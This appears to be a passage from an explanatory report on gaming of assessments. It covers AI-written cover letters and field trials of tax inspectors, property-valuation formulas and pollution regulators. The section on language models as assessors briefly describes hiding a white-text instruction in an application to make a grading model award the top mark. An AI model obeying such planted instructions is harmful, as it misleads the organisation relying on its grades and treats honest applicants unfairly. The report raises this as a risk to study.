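The two kinds of grader disagreed about which group had done better. But among captions of the same length, both gave lower grades to the workers who expected ChatGPT. These workers also pasted text about twice as often, which Almog and colleagues treat as a sign of using outside tools such as a chatbot. Pasting doesn't explain the lower quality, because pasted captions tended to be better.

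Some of this behaviour is gaming and some is a mistaken guess about the assessor. The students who invented successful coin tosses were gaming, since they knew which results paid and misreported theirs. Pasting a chatbot's caption is also gaming if the grade is meant to measure the worker's own skill. The extra length looks more like a bad guess. Almog and colleagues suspect that workers thought a human would prefer short, polished writing, but 100 more characters raised the grades given by graduate students by about 1 point and those given by ChatGPT by only half a point. People who stress their analytical side are trying to game the assessment, but they succeed only if the assessor values that.

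A wrong guess about what an assessment looks for can still make it less accurate. If one applicant describes herself as more analytical than she is and an equally suitable one doesn't, the employer sees a difference in suitability that doesn't exist. The employer could correct the guess by explaining what its system looks for, but this would also help applicants who want to fake those traits.

### When anyone can produce a good letter

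Officials often ask for a letter or personal statement because it is supposed to reveal something that a form does not. Part of its value comes from the effort it takes. Suppose a letter written for a particular job raises a programmer's expected earnings by $5. A good programmer understands the job quickly and writes the letter in $3 worth of time, while a weak one needs $8 worth. Only the good programmer writes it, so the employer can learn something from the letter even if its content is dull. If a chatbot cuts the cost to a few cents for both, both send one and the employer learns nothing.

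Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied cover letters on Freelancer.com, a website for hiring people for short jobs. They used a language model to measure how closely the letters matched the job description in about 2.7 million applications to 61,000 coding jobs posted between 2021 and 2024. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, workers who spent longer on an application wrote more closely tailored letters, and such letters predicted whether the worker would complete the job successfully.

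Employers valued tailored letters. A letter one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less, when the average bid was about $150. By 2024 the same difference was worth only about $15 and no longer predicted successful work. Among letters written with the website's own AI tool, those that took less time tended to be more tailored.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which employers learn nothing from letters. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The model uses data from before ChatGPT, and nobody has observed changes of this size in the real market. Letters still had some value in 2024, so the actual effect by then was probably smaller. In the model, workers as a group lost about 4%, while employers gained less than 1% overall because they saved more on wages than they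 lost by hiring less able people.

Human judges noticed the change. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined more than 5 million applications on the same website in the months before and after it introduced its AI writing tool in April 2023. Workers who used the tool sent letters 1.31 standard deviations more tailored, and those who had previously written the least tailored letters gained the most.

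After the tool arrived, the link between a tailored letter and an employer's reply weakened by 52%. The drop appeared within the first month and was larger among employers who had recently hired people for similar work. Employers could not see who had used the tool, so they also gave less credit to people who had written a good letter themselves. Another AI model, GPT-4, had come out a month before the tool and may have contributed to the drop.

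This is some of the best evidence that people can adapt quickly to a new way of gaming without being told to. But when gaming made the letters less useful, the employers relied more on a formula rather than on soft information. Cui and colleagues found that replies became 22% more strongly related to the worker's reputation score, which the website calculates from past jobs and reviews. A reputation score is harder to fake than a letter, but newcomers don't have much of one, however able they are.

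### Language models as assessors

Organisations increasingly consider using language models to read applications and grade work, partly to save money. In the caption experiment, ChatGPT graded everything for $11.67 plus a day of programming, while the three graduate students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480.

A language model can judge text that a conventional score could not use, and its judgments can resemble a person's. Galdin and Silbert compared their model's ratings of a small sample of letters with those of two human readers, and the model differed from each reader no more than the readers differed from each other. But this similarity means that a letter that impresses a person without good reason may also get a high rating from the model. Their model gave higher ratings to the AI-era letters, although those letters no longer predicted good work.

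ChatGPT also rewarded longer captions, though less than the human graders did. When Almog and colleagues asked it to grade a caption for interest, effort and accuracy all at once, it sometimes gave the same mark and justification for all three. They had to ask about each quality separately to get more careful grades.

An organisation that gives every application to the same model with the same instructions has something close to a fixed score, even if nobody can write down the formula. An applicant with access to the same model can test different letters on it, which applicants usually can't do with a human official who will decide their case. Suppose that small changes of wording shift the model's rating at random, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If she writes ten versions and sends the highest-rated one, she can expect to gain about 8 points without becoming any better qualified.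 The European bank's loan officers did much the same when they kept changing the inputs until the computer approved a loan.

A language model also receives its instructions and the application as text, so an applicant can try to add instructions of her own. She might include a line in white type that tells the model to give her the highest mark. A human reader would not see the line, and would be unlikely to obey it if she did. The caption experiment did not test this, so it may understate how far applicants could sway a model if they tried.

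### Unexpected questions

The judges in the lie-detection studies had no special aids, but a good official has several. At the bank that Agarwal and Ben-David studied, loan officers verified what applicants told them, obtained an outside credit rating, held a long interview, and sometimes called the applicant back to explain a discrepancy. A liar therefore needs a story that also fits documents she does not control.

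Follow-up questions can help an officer tell false stories from true ones even if each question reveals little. Suppose a false story survives an unexpected question 80% of the time and a true one survives it 95% of the time. After three independent questions, 51% of the false stories have survived, compared with 86% of the true ones. The officer could not do this with a written form, because the applicant would see all three questions before answering the first.

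The advantage lasts only while the questions are unexpected. If the officer asks the same three questions for years, applicants will tell each other about them and prepare, and her interview will become as easy to game as a form. She also needs a reason to keep asking. Under the American bank's bonus scheme, a quarter of the formula rewarded quick decisions, and each awkward question could lose the officer a loan.

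People notice new tricks more easily in some jobs than in others. An employer who receives fifty well-tailored letters in a day can see that something has changed, and one who hires for a coding job learns within days or weeks whether the worker was any good. A loan officer may wait two years to learn that an applicant with a convincing story has defaulted, and by then she may not remember what convinced her.

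A language model can now do some of this too, by asking each applicant different questions and following up on the answers, and a lender can afford to use one for every application. Applicants might lie to it more readily than to a loan officer, but the Zurich students are weak evidence of this because they dealt only with a form and a recording, not a machine that questioned them.

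## Field trials of officials against algorithms

Two large trials in Senegal compared officials with algorithms on the same cases and reached opposite results. Tax inspectors were better than a risk score at finding evasion, while a formula valued property far more accurately than officials who visited it. An experiment with pollution inspectors in India and a simulation based on Italian tax audits help to explain the difference. Measuring gaming was not the aim of any of these studies, but their designs show how much of it could have happened.

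### Choosing firms for tax audits in Senegal

Until 2018, Senegal's tax inspectors chose which firms to audit using some rules of thumb, such as skipping recently audited firms, but no formula. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened when the tax authority used a risk score to make half of the choices.

The authority runs two kinds of audit. In a full audit, a team visits the firm and can request information for up to a year. In a desk audit, one inspector checks the firm's returns from her office, and the firm may never find out. For full audits, each tax office chose half of the firms, and the other half were selected using the score. For desk audits, each inspector chose 45% of her own cases, another 45% were selected using the score, and the remaining 10% were drawn at random.

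An earlier version of the study, *How to target enforcement at scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022), explains how the score worked. Some indicators compared a firm's declarations with customs data, government contracts and the reports of its trading partners. If a firm declared sales of $200,000 in a year when the government alone had paid it $300,000, its score would go up. Other indicators flagged firms whose figures were unusual compared with those of similar firms. The researchers wanted a formula that inspectors could easily understand. They also had few results from past audits, so they followed international practice instead of fitting the weights to known cases of evasion.

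The algorithm and the inspectors picked very different firms. Slides on the first round from EDI (2018), the research programme behind the trial, give an average risk score of 95 for the firms the algorithm picked for desk audits. The inspectors' picks averaged 33, not much above the 25 of firms drawn at random. Only 33 of the 779 firms were on both lists. Inspectors also preferred larger firms, which reported 50% to 80% more revenue than the algorithm's picks.

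According to the latest results, audits chosen by the score were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than audits chosen by inspectors, and they detected 47% less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

The estimates have changed considerably. In 2022 the researchers found a gap of only 4 points between the two methods in the share of audits that inspectors started, and about the same evasion relative to firm size. An April 2024 abstract by Brockmeyer still reported similar amounts of evasion under both methods. In a 2025 discussion paper, Bachas and colleagues reported a gap of 18 points and found that the score's audits detected 89% less evasion. The World Bank's edition at first had the same figures. The World Bank now gives 17 points and 47%, as does the *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues,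 2026). The 47% measures the same difference as the 89%, so it is a revision and not a separate result. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), in a World Bank review also titled *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, ran the researchers' code and reproduced every main table and figure. This rules out a copying error but doesn't show whether the researchers used the best method.

It is unclear from the abstracts whether an audit that never took place counts as zero evasion. Suppose it does, and that inspectors complete 80 out of 100 audits they chose themselves and 63 out of 100 that the score chose. The score's list would then yield 21% less, even if every completed audit found the same amount. Part of the 47% may therefore reflect audits that never took place.

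The inspectors carried out both sets of audits, and neither their pay nor their careers rewarded them for working equally hard on each. An inspector who picks a firm herself probably also has some idea of where to look. To help with the unfamiliar cases, the researchers gave inspectors a summary of the main risks and detailed outside data for a random selection of desk audits. Inspectors were more likely to start these audits but did not find significantly more evasion. Lack of information was therefore probably not the main obstacle, but the trial can't fully separate the effect of poor selection by the score from that of weaker effort by the inspectors.

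In the 2022 results, audits selected by the score were more likely than those selected by inspectors to uncover evasion at firms on which other organisations held records, and less likely to do so at other firms. Such records existed for only about 28% of taxpayers. Inspectors' private knowledge seems to have been most valuable where data were scarce. Bachas and colleagues also estimate that a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

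Gaming probably does not explain the score's poor performance, at least in the first round. The authority finished choosing those firms in April 2018, for audits of the 2017 tax year, before any firm had experience of the score. The trial instead supports discretion because experienced inspectors knew things that were not in the data. It also suggests that taking the choice of firm away from inspectors does little to prevent bribery if they still run the audit, since a firm can offer a bribe during the audit.

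### Valuing property in Dakar

Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, worked with the same tax authority on property tax. Property owners in Senegal pay a yearly tax on the rent their property earns or could earn. Most rental agreements are informal, so the authority has no reliable record of rents and has relied on the judgment of officials who visit each property.

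During a census of the Dakar region, carried out mostly between 2021 and 2023, the researchers randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods with over 41,600 properties into two equal groups. In one group, officials asked the owner or tenants about the rent, and made their own estimate if nobody could tell them or the answer seemed unrealistic. In the other, they recorded eighteen features that they could see from outside, such as the state of the fence and the quality of the doors. A formula then predicted the yearly rental value V:

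ln V = α + β ln A + γF + θ₁X₁ + … + θ₁₈X₁₈ + N.

A is the built area, F is the number of floors, N is an adjustment for the neighbourhood, and the X terms are the features that officials recorded. The researchers also calculated a simpler formula without the X terms, which used no information from officials. Professional assessors still supplied the number of floors, although better satellite images could provide it. The main results held when the researchers left out building height.

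Licensed assessors valued 4,916 properties, and the researchers used these valuations to fit the formulas and to judge the results. They compared the methods on 2,289 properties in the neighbourhoods that the census covered.

| | Officials' judgment | Formula with officials' records | Formula without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (million CFA francs) | 8.4–8.5 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Average spread of tax rates, as a share of the median rate | 143% | 60% | 46% |
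| Median tax rate, cheapest fifth (4.4% by law) | 3.8% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Median tax rate, most expensive fifth (8.6% by law) | 1.7% | 5.2% | 6.6% |

An error of 8.4 million CFA francs is about $15,000 in yearly rent. The formula that used officials' records cut the average error by 45%, and the formula without them cut it by 56%. Officials valued the typical property in the most expensive fifth at only 23% of the assessors' estimate. Differences between individual officials explained 34% of the variation in errors under discretion and 9% under the formula that used their records.

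The eighteen features made the formula more accurate when the assessors recorded them, but officials made enough mistakes to reverse this. They had the most trouble with the type of wall cladding, probably because there were six types and telling them apart takes expertise. The mistakes look more like honest error than favouritism. The tablets also hid the predicted value, so officials could not keep changing their entries until they got the number they wanted, the way the European bank's loan officers did.

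The accuracy figures measure agreement with the assessors' valuations, which the researchers also used to fit the formulas. The results barely changed when the researchers tested the formulas on properties left out of the fitting. Formulas fitted to survey answers from owners and tenants were less precise, but they still seemed to do better than the officials.

### Ignorance, bribes and sympathy

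An official who undervalues an expensive house may be mistaken or doing the owner a favour. To tell these apart, Knebelmann and colleagues showed officials photographs of one cheap and one expensive property, told them the neighbourhoods, and asked what each would rent for. Nobody could gain from a wrong answer. On average, the officials still valued the expensive property at 31% of its market value.

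There is little evidence that bribes caused the low valuations in the census. Bribery should have made valuations lowest where the official had met the owner, but in the most expensive fifth of properties, the median valuation was 31% of market value when they had met and 20% when they had not. This difference was not statistically significant. Only 1% of owners later said that someone had asked them for a bribe at any stage of the tax process.

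Together, these findings make ignorance a much better explanation than collusion for the general pattern, but they don't rule out occasional deals. These officials also had less to sell than many tax collectors do, because a different agency sent the bills and collected the money.

Owners could also have misled officials without paying them, by naming a low rent. The researchers therefore looked separately at valuations that officials said they had based on their own judgment and not on anything the occupants told them. The formula using officials' records still did much better than the officials. Most of the officials' errors would evidently have occurred even if nobody had tried to deceive them.

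The photographs also revealed a weakness that owners could exploit. The researchers told half of the officials that the owner had a job and half that he was retired, and the second group valued the same property about 31% lower. In the researchers' survey, retired owners did not have lower incomes or cheaper properties than others, so officials had no good reason for the discount. Many probably gave it out of sympathy, since 42% disagreed that it was fair for a retired owner to pay the tax.

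An owner who learned that officials give retired owners lower values could tell the official that he had retired, whereas the claim would not affect a formula that uses only location and size. But the size of the discount was estimated using hypothetical owners. In the real census, officials gave only slightly lower values to owners with a pension.

### Where local knowledge helped

Officials did relatively well on the cheapest fifth of properties. Their median valuation of these was 83% of market value, while both formulas overvalued them by more than 20%. The formulas still had smaller errors on average, because officials' valuations varied so much, but a government that especially wants to avoid overtaxing poor owners might prefer the officials.

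Some of the officials' success seems to have come from soft information. When they had met the owner, the advantage of the formula that used their records fell from 3.8 million francs to 1.4 million and was no longer statistically significant, though it remained large for expensive properties. An official may learn a good deal from a conversation or a look inside a modest house of a kind she knows, but less when the property is a villa that would rent for many times her own rent.

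Knebelmann and colleagues suggest that a government with this concern could leave the cheapest fifth of properties to officials and use the simpler formula for the rest. The authority would have to predict which properties belong in the cheapest fifth, and it would miss 17% of them. This would also give owners just above the cutoff a reason to make their property look cheaper, though they could do little about its location or size.

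Better officials would not have closed the gap easily. The researchers had to remove the worst 39% of officials before the formula that used officials' records no longer had a statistically significant advantage. Officials did not become more accurate as they visited more properties, and a fact sheet about property values in Dakar made no difference to their answers. Adding their valuations to the simpler formula raised the share of variation it explained only from 86% to 87%, so for most properties the officials had very little useful information that was not already in the formula.

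### Inspecting polluters in India

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tests whether an environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat does any good by choosing which factories to inspect. It compares inspections the regulator chose with inspections assigned at random. According to a summary of the same name by the research centre J-PAL, the regulator agreed to inspect 481 plants more often, which were picked at random rather than by the regulator, while another 479 served as a comparison. Each of the 481 plants got an extra inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, for an average of about three extra inspections per plant over the year.

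The extra visits more than doubled the number of inspections, but compliance with pollution limits rose only slightly. The researchers suspected that most of the random visits had gone to plants that were not polluting heavily. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, half received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In simulations based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that the average random inspection imposed only about half as much cost on a plant as one the regulator chose.

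Plants cannot game a random draw, so the experiment gives some idea of what an organisation loses if it avoids gaming by ignoring everything it knows. If the estimate is right, plants would have to cancel two thirds of the effect of the regulator's chosen inspections before random inspections worked as well.

The study is weaker evidence on how officials compare with scores. The regulator beat only a method that used no information, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted. Choosing plants with a score based on regular emission readings might have worked better, at least until plants learned to tamper with the readings.

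### Replacing the least promising Italian audits

A tax authority that wants to train an algorithm on past audits knows the true tax bill only for people it has audited. Inspectors chose those people for reasons that may not appear in the data. If inspectors audit only restaurants they have heard are hiding income, the algorithm will learn that restaurants are unusually dishonest. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

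Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, in *Refining public policies with machine learning*, found a partial way around this problem in Italy. They had about 19 million tax returns from people who ran their own businesses, and the results of 257,701 audits. The tax agency audits only about 2% of such returns, but it has five years to audit each one, so it later audits some that it passed over at first. The researchers could simulate doing these audits earlier and use their actual results.

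Battaglini and colleagues used a random forest, an algorithm that in this case combined the predictions of a thousand decision trees, to predict how much evasion each audit would find. The tenth of audits with the lowest predictions accounted for only 3.1% of the evasion detected. The researchers replaced these audits with an equal number of later ones with the highest predictions. Detected evasion rose by 39%, and the amount taxpayers promptly paid back rose by 29%.

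The 39% figure assumes that the later audits are a fair guide to what the agency could have found earlier. The algorithm also picked its replacements from returns that agency staff had eventually chosen to audit, so human judgment had already narrowed the list. A more cautious calculation, which replaces the worst tenth of audits with audits of average value, gives a gain of 6.5% in detected evasion and 7.4% in the amount recovered. Even this gain would be worthwhile, since the number of audits stays the same.

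The simulation replaced only a small share of the inspectors' choices, so it does not show that an algorithm could select all the audits. It also gave taxpayers no chance to respond. The algorithm learned how evaders filled in their returns when human inspectors chose the audits, which is the situation Lucas warned about. Most of its financial inputs, such as income, revenue, costs and assets, came from the taxpayers' own returns. If the agency used the same algorithm for years, evaders would have a reason to find out which figures kept them from being selected, and the 39% might shrink considerably.

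### Why the results differ

| | Senegal, audits | Senegal, property | India, pollution | Italy, audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided by judgment | Skilled tax inspectors | Temporary staff with four days' training | Environmental regulator | Tax agency staff |
| Alternative | Risk score | Valuation formula | Random draw | Machine learning for a tenth of audits |
| Known cases for fitting the formula | None | 4,916 expert valuations | Not needed | 257,701 past audits |
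| Main source of inputs | Firms and outside records | Satellite images, with or without officials' records | None | Taxpayers |
| Better result | Inspectors | Formula | Regulator | Algorithm, in simulation |

The results of the two Senegalese trials conflict less than they seem to, because in both the method that drew on more expertise did better. The valuation formula was trained on the judgments of assessors who were paid ten times as much per day as the officials who visited the properties. It cheaply applied expert judgment to thousands of houses that no expert had seen. In the audit trial, the inspectors themselves were the experts, and the score was not trained on their judgment.

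Knebelmann and colleagues stress that the audit trial lacked cases where the true answer was known. With thousands of reliable valuations, a formula's designers can estimate how much an extra floor adds to the rent. Nobody in Senegal had a similar list of firms with their true tax bills, so the designers had to guess how much each discrepancy should raise a firm's risk score. Random audits can supply such a list. Lacoste and Farooq (2025), in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, trained algorithms on data from years when Pakistan chose audits entirely at random. Without such data, a trial may be better evidence about one particular score than about scores in general.

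Evasion is also harder to predict than rent. Location and size explain most of a property's value, whereas a score for evasion relies on a tax return that the firm writes itself. A dishonest firm has every reason to make its return look ordinary, so in a sense some gaming has taken place before the first score is calculated. An inspector who has heard that a shop is always busy has evidence against a return that shows few sales, but the score includes no such evidence unless a customer or supplier has reported to the authority.

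The final difference is who acted on the result. The simpler formula's valuation went straight onto the tax bill, whereas an inspector still had to carry out any audit based on the score. Knebelmann and colleagues cite a finding from the audit trial that 80% of Senegalese inspectors say they welcome help from data. Yet the inspectors completed fewer of the audits that the score selected. An organisation that keeps officials in charge of the work can lose much of a score's value even if nobody outside games it.

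### Whether people had time to learn the rules

The audit experiment ran long enough for firms to learn something. Its entry in a public trial register, *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr, 2019), gives dates from March 2018 to December 2019, and the researchers collected audit results for three yearly programmes up to 2020. But firms had little to learn from. They often didn't know about a desk audit, and a firm that lowered its risk score could still be on an inspector's list or in the random draw. Bachas and colleagues attribute the result to the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data, and do not mention gaming as a cause.

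Owners in Dakar had even less chance, because the census valued each property only once. Officials did not know which method they would use in a neighbourhood until they started work there. A 2025 survey suggests that owners still had not worked out how the methods treated them. Among owners of the most valuable fifth of properties, 58% preferred a formula for their own tax, the largest share of any group, even though the formula raised their bills the most.

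Knebelmann and colleagues expect little gaming of the simpler formula, since it uses only location and built area. The tax rate supports this, because an owner who leaves a floor unbuilt gives up, say, $1,000 in rent to save at most $86 in tax. The features that officials recorded from the street are easier to change. An owner can put off repairing a fence or replacing an old door, which saves the cost of the work as well as tax. So the simpler formula, which was more accurate in the trial, would probably also stay accurate for longer.

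The simpler formula had an average error of 3.7 million francs, compared with 8.4 million for officials. Gaming would have to multiply the formula's error by roughly 2.3 before the officials matched it, even if owners never learned to influence the officials. In the Kenyan experiment by Björkegren and colleagues, showing people the exact formula raised the error of standard rules by 23%. The two figures measure different things, but the margin in Dakar is wide. The Senegalese audit score has no such margin because it had already performed worse than the inspectors.

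The Senegalese trials come close to measuring each method's accuracy before people learn how it works, but the choice between the methods depends on their accuracy afterwards. To measure that, an authority would have to keep each method in the same places for several years, tell people which one applied to them, and then have independent experts check a random sample of cases under each.

Dakar would be a good place to try this. Knebelmann and colleagues already have neighbourhoods where each method was used and a way to obtain independent valuations, and Senegal's tax authority has begun extending formula-based valuation nationwide. Another round of visits by assessors could show whether owners have found ways to lower the formula's valuations, and whether more of them now tell officials that they are retired.
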